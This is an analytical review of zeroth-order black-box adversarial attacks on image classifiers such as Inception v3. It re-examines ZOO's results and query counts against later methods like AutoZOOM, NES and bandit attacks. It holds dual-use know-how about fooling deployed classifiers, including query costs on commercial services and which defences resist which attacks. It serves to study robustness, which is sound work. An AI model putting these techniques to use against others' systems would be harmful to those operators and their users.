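If the largest change is 0.06 in one region and 0.01 in another, the search picks variables in the first region about six times as often. Because it uses the largest change instead of the average, a single pixel with a large change is enough to make the search pick neighbouring pixels more often.

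This can reinforce itself, because variables that the search picks often have more chances to change. Chen and colleagues don't use importance sampling in the 32-by-32 space, which is small enough to search evenly. By the time they turn it on, every region has had a fair chance to be changed. *Polishing Decision Based Adversarial Noise With a Customized Sampling* (Shi, 2020) applies a similar idea to attacks that have access only to labels, using the current noise to estimate how sensitive the classifier is to each pixel.

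### Resetting Adam at the first success

Once the attack succeeds, the margin loss is flat and the search should mainly reduce the distortion. Chen and colleagues found that ZOO-ADAM instead kept raising the target class's probability and lowering the original class's. They attributed this to the same stale averages that cause the overshoot in the two-pixel example.

The overshoot lasts much longer in a large attack space because a variable's averages change only when the search picks it. The two pixels took about 20 updates each to turn back. With 49,152 variables and 128 updates per iteration, 20 updates of every variable take 7,680 iterations.

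Old values last even longer in the average of the squared slopes, because each update replaces only a thousandth of it. The average still reflects the steep slopes of the margin loss, so Adam divides the gentler slope of the squared distance by too large a number and moves back too slowly.

Chen and colleagues therefore reset all the averages and counters to zero when the attack first succeeds, so that each variable's next step depends only on its current slope.

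### The bagel experiment

To test these techniques together, Chen and colleagues chose a photograph that Inception v3 labelled "bagel" with 97.0% confidence. Untargeted attacks in the 32-by-32 space had worked on about nine in ten ImageNet pictures, but not on this one. They made the task even harder by choosing "grand piano" as the target, which had a probability of only 0.0006%, compared with 1.15% for the second most likely label, "guillotine".

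Chen and colleagues fixed c at 10, because searching over c would have taken too long, and ran 20,000 iterations, which took about 260 minutes on one graphics processor. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. By then, the probability of "grand piano" had risen to just over 0.6% and that of "bagel" had fallen to about 0.6%. This changed the label, but the prediction was very weak, with about 99% of the probability spread over the other 998 classes. They describe the final noise as almost negligible and indistinguishable to the human eye.

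They then repeated the attack with one technique removed at a time, a test known as an ablation:

| Version | First success (iteration) | Final L2 distortion | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.425 | 11.7 |
| No Adam reset | 15,227 | 3.479 | 12.1 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.635 | 13.2 |
| No hierarchy | None | – | 62.4 |

The starting loss was about 120, or c times the log-probability margin of 12. Without the hierarchy, the attack reduced the loss by only about half in 20,000 iterations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the attack space. That many iterations give 2.56 million slope measurements, which is 52 for each variable of a 128-by-128 noise picture but fewer than 10 for each pixel value of the full image. This version also still used importance sampling, without any earlier noise to guide it, which may have worsened the result.

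The ablation used one picture and one run per version, so it can show that a technique made a large difference in that case, but not how much it usually helps. ZOO picks variables at random, so another run would probably succeed at a different iteration. The picture was also unusually hard, and an easier one might not need the hierarchy.

The result for the hierarchy is still fairly convincing, because the difference was large and later work supports it. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) estimated slopes from random directions instead of one variable at a time. Its targeted attack on Inception v3 found no adversarial image within 200,000 queries when it searched the full image, but succeeded on all 50 test images when it searched 3,072 variables.

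The evidence for importance sampling is weaker. Removing it delayed the first success by 14%, which could be partly chance. The final distortion was also 6% higher, but the attack then had only 2,597 iterations left to reduce it, compared with 4,773 with importance sampling.

The test of the Adam reset is better controlled. Both versions first succeeded at the same iteration, which suggests they made the same random choices up to that point. The reset then lowered the final distortion by 1.6%, though the gain might differ on other pictures. Tu and colleagues report that resetting Adam at the first success reduced distortion for every attack they tested, but they reset the trade-off constant at the same time and give no separate figures for the two changes.

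### Why smooth noise is usually enough

The extra distortion the attack needs when it uses smooth noise depends on the gradient. If the loss is roughly linear, the best direction in the full space is along the gradient, and the best smooth direction is the one closest to it. The distortion needed grows by a factor of 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the gradient at each pixel were independent of its neighbours', cutting the number of variables by a factor of 64 would typically make the distortion 8 times as large.

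However, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into square tiles and replaced each slope with the average for its tile. The averaged gradients still pointed in fairly similar directions to the originals, even when the tiles were large.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) directly measured how much distortion increases when the noise is restricted to low frequencies. They ran the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack on ImageNet images with this restriction. The attack had exact gradients, so poor slope measurements can't explain the results. The last column shows what would happen if neighbouring slopes were unrelated.

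| Variables | Success rate | L2 distortion compared with the full space | Expected with unrelated slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (full space) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 times | 16 times |
| 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 times | 32 times |

With 2,352 variables, the attack still worked every time and needed only 1.6 times the distortion, but with 147 it failed on almost half the pictures. The distortion figures are calculated from the average squared error that Guo and colleagues report.

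Guo and colleagues suggest that classifiers respond strongly to smooth patterns because these contain most of the recognisable content of a photograph. In support, they found that random smooth noise changed a classifier's label more often than random pixel noise of the same size. They also cite a 2019 study by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker in which noise limited to fine detail did not bring the same benefit, so having fewer variables is not the whole explanation.

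Large images can also take some extra distortion before the change becomes obvious. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the same images at different resolutions. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel needed for an untargeted attack fell about 15-fold from the lowest resolution, 64, to the highest, 400.

ZOO can fail in a small attack space even when the space contains adversarial examples. Tu and colleagues also ran ZOO on their 50 pictures with the same 3,072 variables and the same bilinear enlargement, and it succeeded on 76% of them. Their own method succeeded on all 50, so the space contained adversarial examples for the pictures on which ZOO failed. Those examples may have been further from the originals, since their method's average distortion at the first success was about three times ZOO's. The bagel attack might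 likewise have worked at 32 by 32 with a better search or more time.

Later attacks also search a smaller space. *ZOBA* (2026) does this even on MNIST's small images, because zeroth-order methods slow down as the number of variables grows. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* tests three search methods on three ImageNet classifiers, using low-resolution noise such as a 50-by-50 grid. Untargeted attacks failed on at most 1.6% of pictures, and targeted attacks on at most 3.5%.

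But those attacks could change every pixel value by up to 0.05, which allows an L2 distortion of up to 19 on a 224-by-224 picture. When the same study limited the L2 distortion to 3 and used 2,352 smooth waves, the best of its three standard methods succeeded on only 68.7% of pictures against Inception v3. Smooth noise is therefore more reliable for finding some adversarial example than for finding the closest one.

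The best size for the noise image also varies. Guo and colleagues applied smooth noise to an attack that uses only the predicted labels. They found that larger sizes reduced the distortion quickly at first but then stalled, while smaller ones were slower but continued to improve. This is nearly the reverse of the assumption behind ZOO's schedule, although the two attacks search in very different ways. Guo and colleagues started several sizes in parallel for each image and repeatedly dropped the less successful half, instead of fixing a schedule. The median number of queries fell from 4,020 with ordinary noise to 1,128.

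## How close does it come to the white-box attack, and how many queries does it take?

On small images, ZOO succeeds almost as often as the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack, with little extra distortion. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it succeeds on about nine images in ten, but with three times the distortion. Chen and colleagues reported how many minutes each attack took, so the number of queries has to be worked out from their settings or taken from later experiments.

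### The 2017 tests

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner. They drew 100 random test pictures from each dataset, skipped any that the network already mislabelled, and attacked each remaining picture once for every wrong class, which they count as 900 targeted attacks. They ran the untargeted attacks on 200 pictures per dataset.

ZOO and the white-box attack both used a step size of 0.01 and tried up to nine values of c, starting from 0.01. For each value, the white-box attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations, while ZOO ran for up to 3,000 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. A run ended early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations.

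The ImageNet attack on Inception v3 used 150 pictures that the model labelled correctly. It searched only the 32-by-32 noise picture, kept c fixed at 10, and stopped after 1,500 iterations.

The table gives success rates, followed by average L2 distortion. The last two rows show attacks on a substitute model, using either the Carlini and Wagner attack or the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted |
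|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 2.01 | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.38 | 100%, 0.373 |
| ZOO-ADAM | 100%, 1.50 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 100%, 0.20 | 96.8%, 0.40 | 88.9%, 1.199 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100%, 1.52 | 98.9%, 2.06 | 100%, 0.24 | 97.0%, 0.54 | – |
| Substitute, Carlini and Wagner | 33.3%, 3.61 | 26.74%, 5.27 | 25.3%, 2.97 | 5.3%, 5.74 | – |
| Substitute, one-step | 40.6% | 7.48% | 76.1% | 11.48% | – |

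### Small pictures

Before rounding, ZOO-ADAM's average distortion on untargeted attacks was 1% higher than the white-box attack's on MNIST and 11% higher on CIFAR-10. On targeted attacks, it was 1% lower on MNIST and 5% higher on CIFAR-10.

ZOO's average distortion on MNIST may be lower only because the average leaves out failed attacks. This favors a method that fails on the hard cases, and ZOO failed about 10 times in 900. If the white-box attack needed a distortion of about 3.7 in those ten cases, leaving them out would explain the whole difference. On CIFAR-10, ZOO failed about 29 times. If those cases needed twice the average distortion, ZOO's distortion on the others would be about 9% higher than the white-box attack's, instead of 5%.

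The white-box attack was also not at full strength, because it ran fewer than the 10,000 iterations that most versions run for each value of c. Its average distortion for targeted attacks was about 15% higher on both datasets than the 1.76 and 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for random targets. Different test pictures may account for some of that difference.

ZOO still did well given how few slopes it measured. In 1,000 iterations, the white-box attack gets 1,000 slopes for every pixel value. ZOO's limits allow an average of 490 on MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10.

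A larger test gave similar results. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* reports 1,800 targeted attacks on each dataset. On MNIST, ZOO succeeded 98.8% of the time, with an average distortion of 1.977 compared with 1.962 for the white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 97.6% of the time, with an average distortion of 0.361 compared with 0.332. Pin-Yu Chen co-wrote both this paper and the ZOO paper, and the test used the released ZOO code, so it isn't fully independent. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) shares no authors with the ZOO paper and used different networks. It reports success rates of at least 99.5% on both datasets, but doesn't include the white-box attack for comparison.

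The claim that ZOO nearly matches the Carlini and Wagner attack on small, undefended networks therefore holds up well. It does not extend to newer white-box attacks that find adversarial examples closer to the original inputs.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, ZOO was less effective than the white-box attack. It failed on about a ninth of the pictures and needed 3.2 times the distortion on the rest. The real gap in distortion is probably wider, since the white-box average includes the pictures on which ZOO failed. These results do not support the ZOO paper's abstract, which says the attack is as effective as the white-box attack and names ImageNet among the datasets. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the changes were still invisible to the eye, which is a weaker claim than equal effectiveness.

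Part of the extra distortion comes from the small attack space. Guo and colleagues found that limiting a white-box attack to 2,352 smooth variables raised distortion by a factor of 1.6. If the effect was similar for ZOO's 3,072 variables, another factor of about two is still unexplained. The short run may explain some of it, because 1,500 iterations provide only 192,000 slope measurements, fewer than the number of pixel values in the picture. Chen and colleagues expected more iterations to improve both the success rate and the distortion. The fixed c of 10 may also have been too large for many pictures.

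The sample was also small. With 150 pictures, a success rate of 88.9% is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 93%. There may have been slightly fewer than 150 attacks, since no whole number of successes out of 150 gives 88.9% (133 would be 88.7% and 134 would be 89.3%).

For targeted attacks on ImageNet, the 2017 evidence is the single bagel photograph, which says nothing about how often such attacks work.

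### The most queries each attack could use

Multiplying the iteration limits by ZOO's 256 queries per iteration gives a ceiling for each attack:

| Attack | Iterations per value of c | Queries per value of c | Values of c | Ceiling per picture and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 768,000 | Up to 9 | 6.9 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 256,000 | Up to 9 | 2.3 million |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 1,500 | 384,000 | 1 | 384,000 |
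| ImageNet, the bagel | 20,000 | 5.12 million | 1 | 5.12 million |

Checking the unchanged picture at each iteration would take one more query and add less than half a percent to the query count. Early stopping lowers the totals for MNIST and CIFAR-10, possibly by a lot, but Chen and colleagues do not say how often runs stopped early.

The search over c takes so many queries that the maximum number of queries is higher for a 784-pixel digit than for the bagel photograph. The white-box attack needs at most 9,000 gradient computations for all nine values of c.

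The attack would be harder for an outsider than the paper's times suggest. An untargeted attack on Inception v3 took about 20 minutes on the group's own graphics processor, or 320 queries per second. A customer of an online service may face delays, rate limits and a bill. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite a commercial classifier that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the maximum number of queries on ImageNet would cost about $920 for an untargeted attack and $12,300 for the bagel.

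### What later authors counted

Later researchers who ran ZOO published query counts ranging from about 10,000 to about 2 million for a targeted attack on CIFAR-10.

Much of this disagreement is about when to stop counting queries. Once ZOO has changed the label, it keeps querying the model to reduce the distortion. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* and Tu and colleagues count only the queries up to the first success, while Bai and colleagues include the later ones. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports the median for successful attacks, using the released code with its original settings. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an average over successful untargeted attacks, and its numbers are low enough to suggest that it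 also stopped counting at the first success.

| Source | Type of attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Untargeted | 8,300 | 6,500 | 16,800 |
| *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* | Targeted | 12,161 | 9,982 | 2.11 million |
| *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* | Untargeted | – | – | 15,631 |
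| Tu and colleagues | Targeted | 13,325 to 35,738 | 10,015 to 25,538 | 2.23 million |
| Bai and colleagues | Untargeted | 107,264 | 208,384 | – |
| Bai and colleagues | Targeted | 128,768 | 230,912 | – |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Targeted | 2,118,222 | 2,064,798 | 2,611,456 |

The query ceilings help explain the largest counts. The median that Alzantot and colleagues report for ZOO on CIFAR-10 is 90% of the 2.3 million queries that nine full runs would take, so it almost certainly covers the whole search over c. They report that their attack needs about 2,568 times fewer queries on CIFAR-10. Much of that ratio comes from the extra queries ZOO uses to reduce distortion, since their attack stops at its first success.

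The counts from Bai and colleagues correspond to between 419 and 902 iterations. They probably cover a single run, because even a run that makes no progress lasts about 100 iterations, so trying nine values of c would take at least about 900.

The untargeted ImageNet count of 15,631 queries equals about 61 iterations, or 4% of the 1,500 that Chen and colleagues allowed. ZOO can therefore change a label long before it finds a close adversarial example. *POBA-GA* (2019), which introduces an attack based on a genetic algorithm, reports a much higher count of 264,170 queries for ZOO on Inception v3, with a success rate of 88%. That count would fit an untargeted attack that kept reducing the distortion after its first success.

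Tu and colleagues found that raising the starting value of c from 0.1 to 10 on MNIST cut the average number of queries before the first success from 35,738 to 13,325, but the first adversarial examples had more distortion. Bringing the distortion down to a fixed level took an average of 41,302 queries when c started at 10, not much better than the 47,343 when it started at 0.1.

The low query counts and the low distortions in the 2017 results come from different stages of the attack. About 12,000 queries may be enough to get a 3 classified as an 8, but not to match the white-box attack's distortion.

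*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) lists ZOO as using enough queries per iteration to estimate a full gradient, but ZOO measures only 128 slopes at a time. The paper's estimate of more than 2 million queries for an average ImageNet attack still agrees with the measured counts for targeted attacks.

### Targeted attacks on ImageNet

Success rates for targeted attacks on ImageNet varied widely in later tests. Tu and colleagues found 76% on 50 pictures, *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* reports 78% on 100 pictures with nine targets each, and Alzantot and colleagues found 18% on 100 pictures. The white-box attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in the two papers that tested it.

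The settings probably matter a lot. Tu and colleagues multiplied c by 10 after every 1,000 iterations without a success, which would let attacks that started with too small a value succeed. Alzantot and colleagues kept the original settings and do not explain the low success rate.

Here too, averaging only over successful attacks understates how many queries ZOO needs. Tu and colleagues allowed 20,000 iterations, so each of the 12 failed attacks could have used 5.12 million queries. If they did, then together with the 38 successful attacks, which averaged 2.23 million queries each, ZOO used about 3.8 million queries per adversarial example.

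### Was the substitute model a fair rival?

ZOO's advantage over the substitute attacks is the largest gap in the 2017 results, but ZOO was allowed far more queries. Chen and colleagues built the substitute from 150 pictures and five rounds of Papernot and colleagues' method. If each round doubled the set, the target labelled about 4,800 pictures, and they used the same substitute for every attack. ZOO could use up to 6.9 million queries on a single MNIST digit. The experiment therefore shows that ZOO does better when the number of queries doesn't matter, but not which method an attacker with 5,000 queries should choose.

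For untargeted attacks, the weak substitute results do not generalise. Zhao and colleagues also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on a substitute, and 82% of the examples transferred on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 33.3% and 25.3% in the 2017 tests. They used different models and may have allowed larger changes. Even in the 2017 tests, the one-step attack reached 76.1% on CIFAR-10, but it shifted every pixel value by 0.4, which is easy to see.

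The result for targeted attacks is much better supported. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* reports transfer rates of 30.6% on MNIST and 8.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the original figures. On ImageNet, Suya and colleagues attacked several local models at once, and only 3.4% of the targeted examples transferred. With the best single local model, 0.2% did.

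### Undefended targets

The networks in the 2017 tests had no defences. When Alzantot and colleagues tested ZOO on a version of Inception trained on adversarial examples from other models, its targeted success rate fell from 18% to 6%, with a median of 3.6 million queries. ZOO succeeded 8% of the time against a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels in each picture, and never against one that compresses the picture as a JPEG. Their own attack succeeded at least 89% of the time against all three defences, although they allowed it larger changes in the JPEG test. So a model that withstands ZOO may still be easy to attack by other means.

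## Do other methods make better use of a limited number of queries?

Several later attacks find adversarial examples with far fewer queries than ZOO. In the closest comparison on ImageNet, AutoZOOM first succeeded after an average of 14,229 queries, while ZOO needed 2.23 million. Most of these attacks measure slopes along random directions, which change every pixel at once, instead of along single pixels. But measuring along a random direction gives no more information about the gradient, on average, than measuring along a random pixel. The reduction in queries must therefore come from something else, such as larger steps, a smaller attack space, an easier goal or prior knowledge about gradients.

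### What a measurement reveals

The gradient g is a list of p slopes, one for each pixel, and ‖g‖² is the sum of their squares. If an attacker measures the slopes at B pixels chosen at random, each slope has a B/p chance of being measured, so the squares of the measured slopes add up to B/p of ‖g‖² on average.

A random direction u is a pattern of changes to all the pixels, scaled to a length of 1. Two queries, one on each side of the current picture, give the slope along it, u · g. For any p directions at right angles to one another, the squared slopes add up to ‖g‖², by Pythagoras's theorem. If the directions have a random orientation, none of them has an advantage, so each captures 1/p of the total on average. For B directions:

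average of Σⱼ (uⱼ · g)² = (B/p) · ‖g‖²

This is the same share as for B single pixels. The square root of this share is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients. With 128 measurements and 3,072 variables, the share is 1/24 and the cosine is about 0.2, so a short step along the estimate lowers the loss about a fifth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

Sampling pixels and sampling random directions capture equal shares of the gradient only on average. If one pixel held the whole gradient, a sample of pixels would capture either everything or nothing, while random directions would nearly always capture a little. However, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Prior Convictions*, examined gradients for 5,000 ImageNet pictures and found that no small set of pixels held most of the total. Describing the gradients in terms of wavelets or principal components did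 not concentrate them much either.

The same paper shows that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient cannot do better than least squares, which picks the shortest gradient that fits all the measurements. It also argues that natural evolution strategies (NES), then the leading random-direction method, gives almost the same estimate, but its bound on the difference is too loose to show this. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, the bound allows the two estimates' inner products with the true gradient g to differ by 1.25‖g‖², while the least-squares inner product is only about 0.0003‖g‖². The two inner products still agree on average, because both equal (B/p)‖g‖² in expectation, where B is the number of queries and p is the number of input dimensions.

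### Larger steps

AutoZOOM, by Tu and colleagues, keeps ZOO's loss, its squared L2 distance and its Adam optimiser. It estimates the gradient from one random direction:

estimate = b · [ f(x + βu) − f(x) ] / β · u

Here β is a small distance and b is a scaling factor. The estimate is the random pattern u, scaled and possibly reversed depending on how the loss changes. It is nearly all noise, but Adam's running average cancels some of it over many steps. After the first success, AutoZOOM can average several directions per step to reduce the distortion more precisely. On ImageNet, averaging more than four directions brought little further benefit.

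Tu and colleagues ran both attacks in the same low-resolution attack space with a step size of 0.002. The table shows targeted attacks with bilinear enlargement and a starting value of 10 for the trade-off constant c. The query counts are the average number of queries up to the first success.

| Dataset | Variables | ZOO, queries | ZOO, Adam steps | AutoZOOM, queries | AutoZOOM, Adam steps | Ratio of queries |
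|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 196 | 13,325 | 52 | 612 | 306 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 192 | 10,015 | 39 | 624 | 312 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 3,072 | 2,226,405 | 8,697 | 14,229 | 7,114 | 156 |

AutoZOOM updates every variable after every 2 queries, while ZOO updates 128 variables after every 256 queries. With the same step size, AutoZOOM moves the image much further per query.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. ZOO moves each measured variable by about the step size η in the right direction. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, their average size is 0.8‖g‖/√p, so the loss falls by about 0.4η‖g‖/√p per query. AutoZOOM's estimate for variable i averages gᵢ/p, ignoring the scaling factor, and its typical size is ‖g‖/p. Adam divides one by the other, so the useful part of the movement is ηgᵢ/‖g‖. Adding up the effect over all variables gives a fall in the loss of η‖g‖ per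 step, or 0.5η‖g‖ per query. AutoZOOM's advantage is therefore:

0.5 / (0.4/√p) = 1.25√p

This comes to about 18 for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured ratios of 22 and 16. Larger steps can therefore explain nearly all of the saving on small images, even without random directions providing more information. A larger step size might also have helped ZOO, whose original experiments used 0.01 on these datasets, five times the value in this test.

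For ImageNet, the formula gives 69, less than half the measured ratio. It assumes that the loss falls at a constant rate, which is doubtful over thousands of steps. The search over c probably also put ZOO at a disadvantage. Both attacks raised c only after 1,000 steps without success, so trying a larger value took ZOO 256,000 queries and AutoZOOM only 2,000.

Counting queries only up to the first success also favours an attack that quickly finds an adversarial image with high distortion and reduces the distortion later. On ImageNet, AutoZOOM's first adversarial images had about three times the distortion of ZOO's. Tu and colleagues therefore also counted the queries needed to get below a fixed distortion. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both attacks' first successes were already below this limit on average, so it hardly tested the difference. The MNIST limit was stricter. With c starting at 1,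 ZOO needed 31,322 queries to meet it and AutoZOOM needed 2,320, still a 13-fold reduction.

So AutoZOOM's advantage over ZOO is real for the goal that ZOO was designed for, though the ImageNet ratio probably exaggerates it.

### A smaller attack space

Reducing p raises the share B/p that a given number of measurements captures, as long as the smaller space still contains a useful part of the gradient. Tu and colleagues found that searching fewer variables cut AutoZOOM's queries by 35% to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by at least 95% on ImageNet. ZOO also benefits from searching fewer variables and already did so in the comparison above, so the smaller space does not explain the difference between the two attacks.

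AutoZOOM can also replace bilinear enlargement with the second half of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress pictures into a short list of numbers and reconstruct them, so its output tends to have the patterns of natural pictures. The attacker trains it in advance on other pictures, without querying the target. Using the autoencoder reduced AutoZOOM's queries from 624 to 259 on CIFAR-10, but only from 612 to 510 on MNIST and from 14,229 to 13,525 on ImageNet. It also raised ZOO's success rate on ImageNet from 76% to 92% and lowered its average number of queries to 1.59 million.

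Tu and colleagues still recommend bilinear enlargement for testing robustness, because it needs no training and performs nearly as well.

### An easier goal

Most other successors set a limit in advance on how much the picture can change, often a maximum for each pixel value. They stop as soon as any picture within that limit gets the wrong label, instead of looking for the smallest L2 distortion.

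The NES attack, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimates the gradient using random noise patterns. The attacker queries the model twice for each pattern, once with the pattern added to the picture and once with it subtracted. The difference between the two results is the pattern's weight, and the weighted sum of the patterns is the estimated gradient. The attack then moves every pixel value by the same amount, using only the sign of its estimated slope to choose the direction, and limits the total change to each value to 0.05.

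The attack by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random targets, using a median of 11,550 queries. They describe this as two to three orders of magnitude fewer than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. But their limit allows an L2 distortion of up to about 26, while ZOO's attack on the bagel image ended with a distortion of 3.4.

The looser limit makes an inaccurate gradient much more useful. Suppose that the loss falls in a straight line and that a perfect direction would reach the target at an L2 distortion of 0.96, the average for the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack. If the attacker can go as far as 26, the estimate needs a cosine of only 0.96/26, or 0.037. The squared cosine is B/p, and the allowed distance is 0.05√p, so p cancels:

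B = p · (0.96 / (0.05√p))² = (0.96/0.05)² ≈ 369

Using only the signs lowers the cosine by about a fifth, which raises B to about 580 directions, or 1,160 queries. The real attack needs about ten times as many (11,550), partly because the loss does not fall in a straight line. That is still only 2% of the 536,406 queries needed to measure a full gradient.

Measuring single pixels works much worse than measuring random directions when the change to each pixel is limited. The attacker can change each measured pixel value by at most 0.05 and doesn't know which way to change the others. By the same calculation, reaching the target would require measuring about 12,400 pixel values, which takes about 24,900 queries. Random directions provide no more information, but they let the attacker use the permitted change on every pixel. Under an L2 limit, the attacker could make larger changes to the measured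 pixels, and the two methods would perform equally well.

The NES result therefore shows that a targeted attack on ImageNet can be practical with thousands of queries, but not that NES would find closer adversarial examples than ZOO for the same number of queries.

### Knowing what gradients look like

The limit of B/p applies only if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient's direction. Bhagoji and colleagues tested two ways to measure fewer slopes, only one of which uses knowledge of the data.

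Random grouping divides the pixels into random groups, changes all the pixels in a group together, and gives them the same estimated slope. With groups of seven, an MNIST digit has 112 groups, so the two-sided formula takes 224 queries instead of 1,568. The success rate of a single-step untargeted attack fell from 93% to 63%.

The other method measures slopes along principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of pictures. The first few components of a collection of digits are broad strokes and blobs. To calculate the components, the attacker needs pictures similar to the target's training data, but no queries. With 100 components, the same MNIST attack succeeded 88% of the time. Random grouping did much worse with only slightly fewer measurements, so knowing which patterns are common clearly helped. On CIFAR-10, however, using 400 components reduced success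 from 86% to 67%.

When the attack took many steps, random grouping worked as well as principal components, probably because new groups at each step average out the errors of earlier ones. With about 8,000 queries per picture instead of more than 60,000, these iterative attacks succeeded nearly every time when untargeted and more than 80% of the time when targeted.

Bhagoji and colleagues also report that their attacks ran up to 160 times faster than ZOO. This figure is weak evidence of which method uses queries better, because it compares running time rather than queries and because their attacks had a fixed limit on how much each pixel value could change.

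A fairer test comes from *Prior Convictions*. There, Ilyas and colleagues compared NES with a "bandit" method, named after a class of problems in which a player learns only the result of the move they chose. The method keeps a running guess v at the gradient, and updates it with two queries:

1. Generate a random pattern u.
2. Query the picture after a small move along v + δu and after a small move along v − δu, where δ is a fixed number.
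3. Shift v towards u if the first move raised the classifier's loss more, and away from u if the second did.
4. Move the picture a short distance along v.

NES discards its estimate after each step, but the bandit method carries its estimate, v, forward to the next. This works because successive gradients are similar. The method can also use the similarity between neighbouring pixels by storing one value of v for each 6 by 6 pixel tile, which reduces the number of variables 36-fold.

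Ilyas and colleagues tested the methods with untargeted attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. The query counts in the table are averages over the pictures on which NES succeeded, so the harder pictures that the bandit method also solved do not raise its average.

| Method | Failures, limit per pixel value | Queries, limit per pixel value | Failures, L2 limit | Queries, L2 limit |
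|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, carrying v forward | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandit, also using tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Ilyas and colleagues tested all three attacks with the same pictures, goals and query limit, and tuned the settings of each by the same kind of search. Prior knowledge cut queries by a factor of 2.5 with the per-pixel limit and 2.9 with the L2 limit. The tiles contributed more to this reduction than the running guess, especially with the L2 limit.

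The settings do not suit every model, though. Ilyas and colleagues kept the settings they chose for Inception v3 when they tested VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. The full bandit method failed more often than NES on VGG16 with the L2 limit, at 17.2% compared with 11.6%.

These gains are much smaller than the differences between ZOO and its successors. Knowledge of the gradient helps, but most of the best-known reductions in query counts come from updating every variable with few queries or accepting a larger change to the input.

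### Searching without measuring slopes

Some attacks do not estimate the size of any slope. They try a change and keep it if the score improves.

SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient. It starts with a pattern that moves every pixel value by the maximum allowed, then reverses the signs in a large block and keeps the reversal if the score improves. It repeats this with smaller blocks. The method suits a per-pixel limit because, if the loss is linear, the best change moves every pixel value to its limit, so only the signs matter.

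Square Attack also uses the full limit on how much each pixel can change. Within each random square, it sets the change in each colour channel to the maximum or minimum allowed, and keeps the result if the score improves. A square changes many neighbouring pixels together, so the attack also uses the similarity between their slopes.

SimBA is closer to coordinate descent. It picks one direction from a fixed set, which can be the individual pixels, and tries a step each way. Unlike ZOO, it keeps a trial step that helps the attack, so it doesn't need to measure tiny differences between losses, but its steps have a fixed size.

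Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, compared these three attacks with NES, the bandit method and ZOsignSGD, which resembles NES but uses one-sided slopes. They applied the attacks to a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, rather than directly to the pixels. The latent is processed by a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The method partly converts the original picture into noise, then has the model remove the noise in five steps. A score-based attack with a limited number of queries alters the latent before the first step and after every step.

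The table gives the average accuracy of 11 ImageNet classifiers on the altered pictures, compared with 89.4% on the originals. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Method for changing the latent | Up to 360 queries per picture | Up to 720 queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandit | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
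| SimBA, one coordinate at a time | 79.6% | 70.8% |

SimBA came far behind, which fits the calculation for single pixels under a per-value limit. Each trial changes one value, and the limit keeps that change small, so a few hundred queries leave most of the latent unchanged. The methods that change all the values in each query did best.

The methods might rank differently on ordinary pictures. The bandit method did worse than NES here but beat it on Inception v3, and Square Attack's squares suit the layout of a picture better than that of a compressed latent.

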